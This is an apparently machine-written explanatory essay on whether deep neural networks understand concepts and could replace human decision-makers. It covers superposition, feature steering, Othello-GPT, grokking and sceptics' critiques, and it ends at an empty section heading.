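# Whether deep neural networks understand concepts and can replace human judgement in public institutions

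## Deep networks, concepts and judgement: the terms of the dispute

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes using examples. These networks label photographs, draft letters and legal documents, and estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan or commit another offence. People who argue about them tend to treat two questions as one. The first is whether a network understands the concepts its output seems to involve, such as *dog* or *negligence*, or only processes properties of its input. The second is whether a network could replace the judges, caseworkers and other officials who make decisions on the public's behalf.

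*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in natural-language processing. Of these, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so the split did not simply reflect how well that year's models performed. Some of the disagreement probably arose because people meant different things by "understand" and "concept".

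### How a deep network works

Whatever goes into a network goes in as numbers. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, takes the case of a small picture, 28 pixels by 28, which enters as a list of 784 numbers. The list then passes through a series of layers, each made up of simple units. A unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias), and puts the total through a simple non-linear step. For a whole layer at once:

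y = σ(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of numbers coming in, W the table of weights, b the list of biases, σ the non-linear step, and y the list that goes on to the next layer. The most common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit that uses it receives 0.5 and 0.2, its weights are 2 and −3, and its bias is −0.1. The total is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the unit outputs 0.3. If the second input rises to 0.4, the total drops to −0.3 and the unit outputs 0. These outputs are the unit's *activations*.

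Without the non-linear step, a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing. The step makes the whole network a function built of flat pieces that meet at creases. Freeborn shows this with a toy network that he trained on 262,144 points sampled from a smooth landscape with a peak and a crater, which the network reproduced as a patchwork of small flat facets. He writes that, taken literally, neural networks are sophisticated curve fitters, though he goes on to argue that a curve fitter can have a degree of understanding.

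Training sets the weights, which usually start out random. The computer feeds in an example for which the right answer is known, such as a picture with the label "cat", and a formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from that answer. An algorithm then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. This process repeats many times across all the examples, without a programmer writing any rules for recognising a cat.

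Engineers test a network on examples held back from training because a perfect score on the training examples does not show that the network has picked up a real regularity. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave networks training examples with random labels, and the networks fitted those labels perfectly. The same kind of network, given true labels, also did well on examples it had never processed, and that success needs explaining.

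A language model goes through the same procedure with text. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the general task as predicting a hidden part of the input. For the models behind today's chatbots, the hidden part is the next *token*, a word or a fragment of one. Given "The court dismissed the", the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, with "appeal" and "claim" presumably near the top. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. To produce text, the computer picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again. After this initial training, developers usually train the model further to steer its output towards what users want.

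### Two meanings of "feature"

Sceptics and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the insides of networks, use the word "feature" differently. Sceptics often complain that networks respond to "mere features", while the researchers report finding "features" for the Golden Gate Bridge.

In the sceptic's sense, a feature is a property of the input, such as a pointed ear in a photograph or the word "not" in a sentence. In the second sense, it is something inside the network, usually a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with two units has two activations, which one could plot as a point on a sheet of paper. A layer with a thousand units needs a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a particular mixture of units. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness"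 direction. When an input's activations lie far along this direction, the network at that layer represents the input as strongly involving fur.

According to a popular hypothesis, these directions combine by addition. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives a simplified example in two dimensions. If *dogs* has the vector (2.0, −0.3) and *jump* has (0.6, 1.8), then the sentence "dogs jump" has their sum, (2.6, 1.5).

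Even within interpretability research, the meaning of "feature" varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things the word can refer to: single neurons, directions, the elements of a dictionary that a second network learns from the first network's activations, and parts of a circuit. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses "feature" only for the pattern in the input and calls the direction that encodes it a "feature vector".

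Part of the dispute over "concepts or mere features" is verbal. One person says that a network responds only to features, meaning fur texture and ear shape. Another replies that it has a feature for *cat*, meaning a direction in its internal activations. Both can be right because they are using "feature" in different senses.

Defining the terms does not settle the whole dispute, because having a direction for cats may still differ from having a concept of cats. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets a reasonable standard for the direction. It should predict the presence of the concept, and it should also play a causal role, so that pushing the activations along it changes the network's behaviour. Researchers have found a direction of this sort that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but they caution that it may be only one of several internal structures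 tied to refusal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly points out that sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for splitting activations into directions, do not produce a unique split.

The philosopher of science Boge (2024) argues in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that a network does not necessarily possess concepts just because people can describe its internal states in terms of them. The remaining question is whether any internal state does for the network what a concept does for a thinker, and the answer depends on what concepts do.

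### What it takes to have a concept

The usual view in cognitive science is that a concept is a kind of *representation*, an internal state that stands for something, is used that way by its owner, and can be wrong. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a concept from the information a person keeps under it. Someone who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles is badly wrong about arthritis, but the belief is still about arthritis. Whether a machine's mistakes show that it lacks a concept therefore depends on the kind of mistakes it makes.

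How demanding to make the definition is a matter of choice. Boge points out that one could rule networks out before examining any of them by choosing a rich enough definition. The more interesting test uses modest criteria, of the kind some animals meet, and he draws his mostly from two sources.

Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, uses systematic recombination as her central criterion for conceptual thought. She illustrates it with an imaginary dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats a third dog as a threat. A natural explanation is that the first dog has separate representations of the two other dogs and of the two roles, and can combine them in different ways, rather than having one fixed reaction to each dog.

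Camp's second criterion is independence from the present stimulus. Many animals can head for a distant place by a route they have never taken, so they must represent something that is not in front of them. Shea (2022) thinks experiments tend to neglect this aspect of concepts because it is easier to show participants something and record how they sort it than to study thinking not prompted by a current stimulus.

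Boge sets out a third criterion, from Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels (2007), that a creature can have one concept only if it has a small net of them. To have a concept of red, it also needs concepts of a contrasting colour and of at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as round and square. Either colour can combine with either shape, but nothing is both round and square. A creature with such a net treats red as a colour, when it might otherwise only react to red things.

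Finally, a concept remains the same concept from one use to the next, even though experience can correct or enrich it.

Newen and Bartels had in mind a real African Grey parrot named Alex. Pepperberg (1987), in *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*, showed him two objects at a time, for instance a yellow rawhide pentagon and a grey wooden one, and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" He had to name the category ("color", "shape", or "mah-mah", his word for material), so "yellow" would have been an error. Training used only a few familiar objects (red, green or blue, triangular or square, rawhide or wood), and the people who tested him had never trained him on this task, which made it less likely that they cued him.

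Alex was right on 69.7% to 76.6% of trials with familiar objects outside the training set, and on 82.3% to 85% with objects whose combinations of colour, shape and material were new to him. Where only one category fitted, guessing among the three words would have scored about a third. Oddly, he did better on the unfamiliar objects, perhaps because he tried harder when a correct answer won him something new. Pepperberg also tested whether he was answering the question or just reacting to the pair, and found that his answers depended on which question he heard. In a follow-up, *Comprehension of “absence” by an African Grey parrot* (Pepperberg, 1988), she taught him to say "none" when nothing was the same or nothing was different, and he scored 80.9% to 83.9% on familiar pairs outside the training set.

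This is good evidence for recombination and for a net of contrasts, but weaker evidence for independence from the stimulus, because the objects were always in front of Alex. His requests are better evidence for that. He would ask for things ("I want cork"), and if someone offered him a substitute, he usually said "no" and asked again.

Not everyone accepts the criteria. The philosopher Robert Brandom would require more. He compares parrots to thermostats because he thinks neither grasps what follows from its responses. *What Frege asked Alex the Parrot* (2020) argues against him in defence of Alex. Quilty-Dunn would require less, and denies that a representation must be independent of the stimulus to be a concept. The modest criteria are a working standard between these positions.

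These criteria have to be adapted before they can be applied to a network. A network computes only when it receives an input, so the test of independence has to be whether it can use its representation of something that the input neither shows nor names. Recombination is easier to apply. A network trained on striped zebras and plain buses should be able to handle a striped bus. Boge thinks that networks have something short of concepts, which he calls functional concept proxies, though he accepts that later systems might have a better claim to having concepts.

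### Understanding and judgement

*Understanding* is a grasp of how things in some domain are related, shown by handling new cases correctly. It comes in degrees. On Freeborn's account, a system that only memorises its training examples has none, while a system has a lot if its internal model captures the regularities compactly and predicts well under many conditions. Mitchell and Krakauer tie humanlike understanding to concepts, meaning mental models that include causes. They use the language model BERT to show why a good test score is not enough to establish understanding. BERT came close to human performance on a test about arguments, but fell to roughly the level of guessing when researchers altered the test so that words such as "not" no longer served as clues to the answer.

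*Judgement* is deciding what to do in a particular case when no rule settles it, and taking responsibility for the decision. Suppose the law lets a tribunal accept a late appeal if there was "good reason" for the delay, and a woman files two weeks late because her mother was dying. No list of good reasons decides the matter. The tribunal member has to weigh this delay and this explanation, and then answer for the result. Lawyers use the term *discretion* for the freedom the law leaves an official in such a case.

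### Two questions, four combinations

Understanding and fitness to decide do not always go together, including in cases that have nothing to do with neural networks. Here, something is "fit to decide" if it would be right to leave a given decision to it.

| | Fit to decide | Unfit to decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands** | An experienced judge who hears a contract case between two strangers | The same judge, when one of the parties is her brother |
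| **Does not understand** | A short program that works out from a date of birth whether someone has reached pension age | The same program, if an agency used it to choose which children to take into care |

A judge hearing her brother's contract case still understands contract law, and she may know the facts better than any colleague would, but she is not impartial, and no amount of understanding makes up for that. A program that applies a pension rule does not understand what a pension is, but this does no harm because the rule leaves nothing to judge. Fitness to decide depends on both the decider and the particular decision, so it makes little sense to ask whether "AI" is fit to decide in general.

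Evidence that a network has the concept of negligence would therefore not show that it should hear negligence cases, and evidence that it predicts reoffending better than judges do would not show that it knows what an offence is. Linking the two questions requires a further premise. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith offers the premise that judgement requires understanding what one's representations are about, and that mere "reckoning" with them is not enough. Someone who cares only about the accuracy of decisions would reject that premise, even if they agreed entirely with Smith about what networks understand.

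## The case that deep networks form concepts

The argument from hierarchy starts with networks that classify images. Their early layers respond to lines and edges, later layers to patterns made of lines and edges, and the last layers to whole objects. This hierarchy is central to *Deep learning*, a 2015 review of the field by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, which describes each layer as turning the representation it receives into a slightly more abstract one. If people get a concept of *chair* by abstracting from many particular chairs, a network with enough layers might form something similar.

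Combining edges into shapes is not enough to recognize chairs, because their appearance varies too much. The philosopher Cameron Buckner points out in R&D World's *Artificial Intelligence Helps Reveal How People Process Abstract Thought* (2018) that a chair seen from the front looks little like the same chair seen from behind or above. Engineers call such differences *nuisance variation*, a term that also covers differences in size and position in pictures, and in pitch and tone in sounds.

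Buckner argues that convolutional image networks overcome this variation by what he calls *transformational abstraction*. These networks run the same small detectors over every part of a picture. Some units detect a pattern, such as a vertical edge. A pooling unit then passes on the strongest response among several neighbouring detectors, but not which detector produced it. If four neighbouring edge detectors output 0, 0.9, 0 and 0, the pooling unit outputs 0.9. If the edge moves one place to the right, the detectors output 0, 0, 0.9 and 0, and the pooling unit still outputs 0.9. The next layer detects combinations of these more tolerant responses, and after many rounds the network can respond in much the same way to very different views of a chair.

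Buckner thinks this supports empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience. Empiricists from Aristotle to Locke relied on a faculty of abstraction but had no good explanation of how it worked, and he believes these networks provide one. An opponent could reply that engineers built the pooling units in, so some of the tolerance does not come from experience. Still, the network starts with only a general way of ignoring small shifts, and nobody gives it a definition of a chair.

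### A network for "same"

Two layers of arithmetic are enough to show the pattern of detecting and then discarding. Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x − y)

h2 = ReLU(y − x)

output = h1 + h2

For the pair (3, 5), h1 = ReLU(−2) = 0 and h2 = ReLU(2) = 2, so the output is 2. For (7, 7), both hidden units receive 0 and the output is 0. Neither hidden unit can go below zero, and one of them is above zero whenever the numbers differ. The output is therefore zero only when x and y are equal, and this holds for every pair, including pairs not used to set up the network.

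A single unit could not do this. Its weighted total for (4, 4) is always halfway between its totals for (3, 5) and (5, 3). If it responds to both unequal pairs, those totals are positive, so the total for (4, 4) is also positive and the unit wrongly responds to an equal pair. The extra layer solves the problem by handling "x is larger" and "y is larger" separately before merging them. The merged output carries no information about which number was larger or what the numbers were.

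Alex the parrot similarly had to ignore the particular objects when asked "What's same?" But the little network is far more limited than Alex. It can compare only the two numbers on its input lines and has nothing to combine with *same*, whereas Alex could apply *same* to colour, shape or material.

The example also doesn't show what a network would learn, because its weights are chosen by hand. Freeborn recounts an experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used only even numbers to train a network to output whatever number it received. The network handled other nearby even numbers but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones. A network may be able to represent a fully general rule that it would never learn from a narrow set of examples.

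According to the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes, so great depth is not strictly necessary. The argument for many layers is that they let a network build complicated detectors out of simpler ones and reuse the simpler ones elsewhere. Researchers have to look inside a given network to find out whether it does this.

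### Many directions in few units

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe *superposition*, the leading explanation of how a layer can represent more features than it has units. It can do so if the directions that represent the features overlap slightly. If every feature needed its own unit, a layer with a thousand units could represent only a thousand features, far too few for a model that processes text about bridges, tax law and sarcasm.

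The activations of a layer with two units form a plane, which can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only feature A is active, at strength 1, the reading along A's direction is 1 and the readings along B and C are both −0.5. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, which correctly leaves only A. If A and B are both active at strength 1, they interfere and both readings drop to 0.5. Superposition therefore works well when few features are active at once, and a passage about the Eiffel Tower, for example, rarely activates the features for quantum physics.

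Larger layers have room for many more directions that are nearly at right angles, because the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100,000 directions in 100 dimensions, at least one pair must be nearly six degrees away from a right angle, so a claim quoted by Beckmann and Queloz, that this many can easily fit with all of them between 88 and 92 degrees apart, cannot be right. The general point still holds, because language models have far more than 100 dimensions and can tolerate some interference.

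Superposition makes single units hard to interpret, since each may take part in dozens or hundreds of features. Researchers try to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reproduce a layer's activations using a hidden layer much larger than the original one. A penalty during training keeps most of those hidden units near zero, so a few active units have to account for each input. Researchers then name each unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Beckmann and Queloz regard superposition itself as a working hypothesis that could still be wrong.

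### How depth lines directions up

A direction for *square* would not be much of a concept if red squares and blue squares each needed a different one. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, analysed how far such directions line up during training. Suppose a network receives pictures of red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Averaging the activations for red squares and subtracting the average for red circles gives a direction, u_red, from circle to square among red things. The blue pictures give u_blue in the same way. The cosine of the angle between them serves as a score:

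α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖)

Yang and colleagues call this score *abstraction*. A score of 1 means the two directions are parallel, and 0 means they are at right angles. The higher the score, the better a classifier trained only on red shapes to tell squares from circles will do on blue ones. This comes close to the criterion of recombination, since a high score means the network represents shape the same way whatever the colour.

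For a simplified network with L hidden layers, they proved that at the end of training

arctanh α_final = (1/(L+1)) arctanh α_inputs + (L/(L+1)) arctanh α_targets

Here α_inputs is the score of the raw inputs, α_targets the score of the answers the network learns to produce, and α_final the score in the last hidden layer. The function arctanh stretches the scale near 1. On this stretched scale, the final score is a weighted average of the other two, and each added layer gives more weight to the targets. If the inputs score 0.2 and the targets 0.9, one hidden layer gives a final score of 0.68, four layers give 0.84, and nine give 0.87. If the inputs score higher than the targets, adding layers lowers the final score.

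In this theory, depth makes the network's internal geometry more like that of the answers it is trained to give, so the abstraction depends on those answers. In ordinary image classification, people chose them. A sceptic could say that the concept was already in the labels. This seems partly right, though children also learn many categories from adults who label things for them.

The proof covers only linear networks, which have no non-linear step and so cannot compute *same*. It also assumes just two concepts with two values each, and rather symmetrical data. Yang and colleagues then analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer and a non-linear step. They considered two types of step and found that neither could raise a positive score and both generally lowered it, which means that the non-linear step tends to blur the network's concept directions.

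Their experiments suggest that the effect of depth holds outside the simplified setting. In small image networks that they trained 20 times over, final scores rose with the number of layers, and within an eight-layer network they rose from layer to layer. In the language model Gemma 4, they tested 18 bilingual concepts, such as the change from an English word to its Spanish equivalent. Skipping one non-linear step near the end of the model raised the score for all 18. Classifiers trained on these directions were at least as accurate as before for 17 of the concepts, but the average gain was only about one percentage point.

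### Testing the Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a sparse autoencoder to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One of these, now the best-known feature in a language model, appeared to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz describe the tests that support this interpretation.

The researchers first tested sensitivity, meaning whether the feature responds when the bridge comes up. It responded to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in other languages, and to images, so it was not just detecting a particular string of letters. But a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would have passed the same test.

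The next test was specificity, which concerns what else activates the feature. The feature reached its strongest activations only when the Golden Gate Bridge was in the input, although similar bridges or other San Francisco landmarks might activate it weakly. A general bridge feature would also activate strongly for other bridges. But the feature could still have been a by-product with no effect on the model's output.

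To test whether the feature affected the model's answers, the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum while the model was running, a technique known as steering. When asked about its physical form, Claude usually answered that it had none, but under steering it claimed to be the bridge and described its orange colour and towers.

The steering result shows that the feature can affect what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about the feature's normal role, because the feature was set to ten times its maximum, far outside normal operation. A direction that only made bridge-related words more likely might also have made the model write a lot about bridges. A better test would replace the feature, at ordinary strength, with one for the Brooklyn Bridge and check whether the model's answers about the city, the colour and the designer all changed to match.

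### A correlate or a representation?

All three tests leave room for a more basic objection. Any system that predicts a complicated process well will contain internal quantities that correlate with parts of that process. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a climate model with no variable for jet streams. Someone who knew what to look for could find the jet streams in the model's numbers, but few people would say that the model understands them. Likewise, researchers may be able to read off the bridge feature even though it represents nothing for the network.

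One reply appeals to *functional role*, the idea that an internal state represents a thing if the way the system uses that state explains the system's success in dealing with the thing. Steering the bridge feature gives this reply some support, and a small model called Othello-GPT gives it much more.

In the board game Othello, players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's discs when they trap them between their own. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move from written lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its moves were nearly always legal, even in games that began with an opening they had removed from training. Such games make up about a quarter of all possible games. They then trained a *probe*, a separate small network, to predict the state of each square from Othello-GPT's activations. The probe's error rate was as low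 as 1.7%.

A successful probe might still have found only a correlate. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations so that, according to the probe, a disc on one square had switched colour, without changing the list of moves. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Freeborn reports that this worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. The model could not have memorised what usually follows such positions, because they never occur.

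Othello-GPT also does well on independence from the present stimulus. Its input is a list of moves, and the move that placed a disc does not settle the disc's present colour, because later moves may have flipped it. The model therefore has to use a representation of the board, which the input does not show.

A second reply appeals to *selection history*. Biologists say that the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping is what helped earlier hearts to be passed on. Beckmann and Queloz report a similar argument about language models by Mollo and Millière. Training keeps the adjustments that reduce prediction error, and so can give an internal state the function of indicating something. That function supplies a standard of correctness, which a mere correlate lacks. For example, if a direction has the function of indicating the Golden Gate Bridge, it is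 in error when it becomes active for the Brooklyn Bridge, whether or not anyone notices.

Selection history does not settle exactly which function a state has. Training rewarded the bridge feature for helping to predict text, so perhaps its function is to indicate that words about the bridge are coming. Similarly, philosophers have long argued over whether a state in the frog's brain represents flies or small dark moving things, because frogs snap at both. A state's functional role can narrow the options. Othello-GPT's predictions followed the altered board, which makes it hard to maintain that its internal states only track which moves tend to occur together.

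Together, the two replies answer the claim that a network's internal states can only be correlates. They do not show that every named feature is a representation, and a representation counts as a concept only if the network can also recombine it with others.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think of understanding as grasping connections, and they sort the evidence by what a model connects.

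In *conceptual understanding*, the model connects different appearances of the same thing, as when a photograph and a phrase in another language both activate the bridge feature. In *state-of-the-world understanding*, the model connects features in ways that match how the facts are connected. For instance, a layer's weights might activate a feature for "in San Francisco" whenever the bridge feature is strongly active. Othello-GPT goes further because it updates its representation as the game proceeds. In *principled understanding*, the model connects many facts through a single rule that generates them.

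The second tier includes another example of a model representing something its input does not mention. When Claude 3.5 is given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", its feature for basketball becomes active. The model uses at least two pathways at once. One responds to "plays" and "sport" and promotes a range of sports, while another responds to the name, promotes basketball and suppresses the alternatives.

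For the third tier, their main example is *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, starts getting new cases right. The best-understood case involves addition on a loop. On a clock, 9 + 5 gives 2, because the count starts again after 12. Nanda and colleagues used a loop of 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 gives 13 (126 − 113). They trained a one-layer transformer (the design behind most language models) on some of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

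When they examined the weights, they found a method that involved neither a table of answers nor ordinary carrying. The network places each number at an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and gives each candidate answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) / 113)

The correct answer always scores 1, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. The number k sets how fast the circle turns. For 55 + 71 with k = 1, the wrong answers 12 and 14 score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish them reliably from the correct answer. With k = 20 they fall to 0.44, but 30 scores 0.998. Adding the scores for the two values of k gives 2 for the correct answer and at most about 1.87 for any other. The values 1 and 20 are only for illustration. The trained network combined five circles in this way.

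Nanda and colleagues also switched off different parts of the network at different stages of training, and found that the general method was developing while accuracy on new pairs was still poor. Accuracy rose sharply when *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the general method. Without this penalty, the network keeps memorising.

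This is strong evidence that training can turn many examples into a rule, but it comes from a very small domain. The network's inputs are 113 arbitrary symbols, and it could not count objects. As Freeborn remarks, nothing suggests that it has a general grasp of arithmetic.

The rule also stays fixed after training. Beckmann and Queloz treat working out a new rule on the spot as a separate ability. They describe language models as weak at this on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few examples. Later models have done much better on the first version of these puzzles, although one cannot tell from a score how a model found the answers.

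### Freeborn's account: real but fractured

Freeborn tries to identify what all the successful cases have in common. He proposes that a system understands a property of something if it contains an internal model that tracks the property without memorising it, the model is properly connected to the thing, and the system can use the model to make predictions.

Freeborn calls the connections *bridge principles*. In Othello-GPT, one of them is the convention that matches each input token to a square on the board. Without it, the network's numbers would not be about Othello. To prevent researchers from adding bridge principles afterwards to rescue a claim of understanding, Freeborn counts them as part of the system only if they are fixed in advance and run automatically. The understanding therefore usually belongs to the whole pipeline, from input to interpreted output, and not to the network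 alone.

To tell a model from a memorised table, he proposes a test of stability. Let ω be a situation, π a change that should not matter to the property in question, and p̂ the system's prediction. Then for all such changes

p̂(ω) ≈ p̂(π(ω))

A cat classifier should give the same answer when the cat moves from a sofa to a lawn. The two-layer network for *same* passes a similar test, since adding 10 to both numbers turns (3, 5) into (13, 15) and the output remains 2. Freeborn accepts that what "should not matter" depends on the question. For example, lighting is irrelevant to whether a photograph shows a cat but relevant to when it was taken.

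One of Freeborn's own experiments concerns a torus, the surface of a doughnut. He trained a small network on points in space, each labelled with a number that depended on its position relative to the surface. No example contained any information about holes, but the surface the network learned had exactly one, like a real torus. Extracting the surface and counting the hole required separate software, and Freeborn is inconsistent about whether this software is part of the system or only the investigator's tool. Under his own rule about bridge principles, that determines whether the system itself could derive anything about holes.

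In another experiment, Freeborn used Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, which Kepler had used to work out that the planet's orbit is an ellipse. A network trained to predict the planet's position in the sky from the date fitted curves to the observations but had no representation of an orbit. When Freeborn built Kepler's elliptical orbit into the system, it estimated the ellipse's eccentricity (how far it departs from a circle) at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093.

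Freeborn concludes that networks often have real understanding, but that it is usually *fractured*. They use different local methods for different regions of a problem, and their variables may not be the natural ones for the subject. He attributes this to training. Many patchworks of partial solutions fit the data well, they are easier to reach by small adjustments than a unified solution, and once the error is low there is little pressure to reorganise. The network that learned addition on a loop was an exception because weight decay kept up that pressure and the task had a simple rule to find.

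Large language models seem to fit this description, although Freeborn leaves a full treatment of them for later. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates that the sum is about 92, another computes that its last digit is 5, and a third that it ends in 95. The model combines these results to get the answer. Even Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its board representation in the last moves of a game, when simpler rules of thumb may be enough.

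A patchwork is compatible with understanding, since much of what people understand is patchy too. Freeborn gives the example of a physicist who catches a ball without solving Newton's equations. But a patchwork makes it harder to claim that networks have concepts, because a concept is supposed to stay the same from one use to the next. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on a language model that contains a circuit for the logical form of arguments. The model is still less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are absurd, such as that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, because other mechanisms outweigh the circuit. People make the same sort of mistake, but they can often notice it and go back to the rule. Beckmann and Queloz doubt that language models have the central control needed to do this.

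## The case that deep networks process features without concepts

People who deny that networks have concepts usually accept most of the evidence for the other side, including that later layers respond to more complicated patterns and that researchers can find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. They doubt that this amounts to having concepts, for several independent reasons. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that passing numbers from layer to layer does not combine meanings. Boge argues that networks have stand-ins for concepts, which fail where a real concept would work. The philosopher John Searle, and later the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, argued that manipulating symbols alone gives no access to what they mean.

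### Composing functions and composing meanings

Duede thinks readers of the review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, and of similar accounts of layers, easily confuse two kinds of composition. Composing functions means feeding the output of one into the next. If the first adds one and the second doubles, 3 becomes 8. Composing meanings means combining the meanings of words into the meaning of a phrase, as in "brown cow".

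A network composes functions, but it composes meanings only if its earlier layers pass on something that already has a meaning, and the layered design can't establish that they do. Duede's example is a network that predicts how much energy a compound releases or absorbs when it forms from its elements. Its developers noticed that the first layer grouped elements roughly as the periodic table does, while later layers responded more to interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry and cited the review's account of layers in support, but Duede argues that this reasoning assumes what it should prove.

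Duede argues that meaning does not necessarily pass up through a network's layers. He gives the example of a photograph of a painting of an orchard. The photograph preserves much of the information about the orchard, but he says it represents the painting. In the same way, the fifth layer might represent the fourth without representing anything in the world.

This reply seems too strict. A photocopy of a street map is a copy of a map, but it also represents the streets, and people can use it to find the station. Whether a copy represents something depends on how someone or something uses it, and there is sometimes independent evidence of that use. When researchers changed the activations read as Othello-GPT's internal board, its predicted moves changed to fit. This is a reason to read those activations as a board, and it doesn't depend on the network having layers.

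Duede's conclusion is also limited to whether the parts of a network correspond to parts of the world as the terms of a good scientific model do. He grants that networks have representations in the sense common in neuroscience, meaning internal states that help to produce behaviour. That sense is closer to the one at issue in the debate about concepts. His argument therefore removes a popular reason for believing that networks have concepts, which is their architecture, but it does not affect the evidence from experiments.

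### Which assumptions survive

Freiesleben (2023) reviewed that evidence in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. He started from an argument common among machine-learning researchers: people need concepts for hard tasks such as classifying videos, so networks that now do these tasks must have developed the same concepts. He found that this argument assumes networks work well, learn human concepts, and store each concept in a single unit.

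He concludes that there is strong evidence that networks work well, although the theory explaining why is still shaky. But good performance does not show that a network uses human concepts, because there are many ways to do a task. A network that tells sweaters from shoes might use their shapes, or cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. Or it might use a fine pattern in the knitting that people ignore, or a background colour that happens to appear with sweaters in that collection of pictures.

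Freiesleben finds mixed evidence on whether networks learn human concepts. One point in favour is that engineers can adapt a network trained on one set of images to another task with little new data, which would not work if the network had learned only the quirks of the first set. A method from Kim and colleagues offers more specific evidence. They collect pictures with and without some property, such as redness, and record a layer's activations for each. They then find the boundary that best separates the two groups of activations, and take the direction at right angles to it as the direction for "red". If moving the activations along this direction changes how the network classifies fire engines, the network uses something like redness to recognise them.

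But the pictures may not show which property a direction represents. If basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction for "basketball" may actually represent "orange". Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, connects this with a problem that the philosopher W. V. Quine raised about translation. Where a person sees a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and both descriptions fit the same part of the picture. Räz still thinks these methods show that networks learn some relations between concepts. In one study, a network trained to label scenes such as airfields and hangars developed a unit for planes, which partly answers the complaint that the concepts were already in the labels.

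*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) gives another reason for doubt. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate, and nothing in a network's training requires it to communicate. This is a good point about image classifiers, but it seems weaker for language models, which learn from what people have written to one another.

The assumption that single units detect concepts has the weakest support. The main evidence for it is a study by Bau and colleagues, who compared the part of a picture that activated a unit most strongly with the part that people had marked as, say, a plane. Their score divides the overlap by the total area the two regions cover. If each region has 100 pixels and they share 46, the score is 46/154, or about 0.30. Freiesleben reports that even the best examples shown reached only about 0.30, and that Bau and colleagues counted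 a unit as detecting a concept from a score of 0.04. Two regions of 100 pixels reach that score with only 8 pixels in common. Even with this low threshold, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while "airplane" matched as many as 37 units in one network.

Freiesleben also requires that removing a unit damage the network's handling of the concept. In a follow-up study, removing units lowered accuracy on the relevant class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. He expects removing all 37 airplane units would also do little harm, but this is a guess, and the losses could add up.

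Many who think networks have concepts would readily give up the claim that single units represent them, since superposition makes a poor match between units and concepts likely. *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2023) likewise places a network's representations in patterns of activation across a layer.

Networks still work well, and they probably learn some human concepts along with some that people don't use. However, Freiesleben's standard for having a concept is fairly low. He asks whether a system can tell what a concept applies to and perform tasks with it, but not whether it can recombine concepts, so a network could meet his standard and still fail Camp's.

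### Textures, patches and shortcuts

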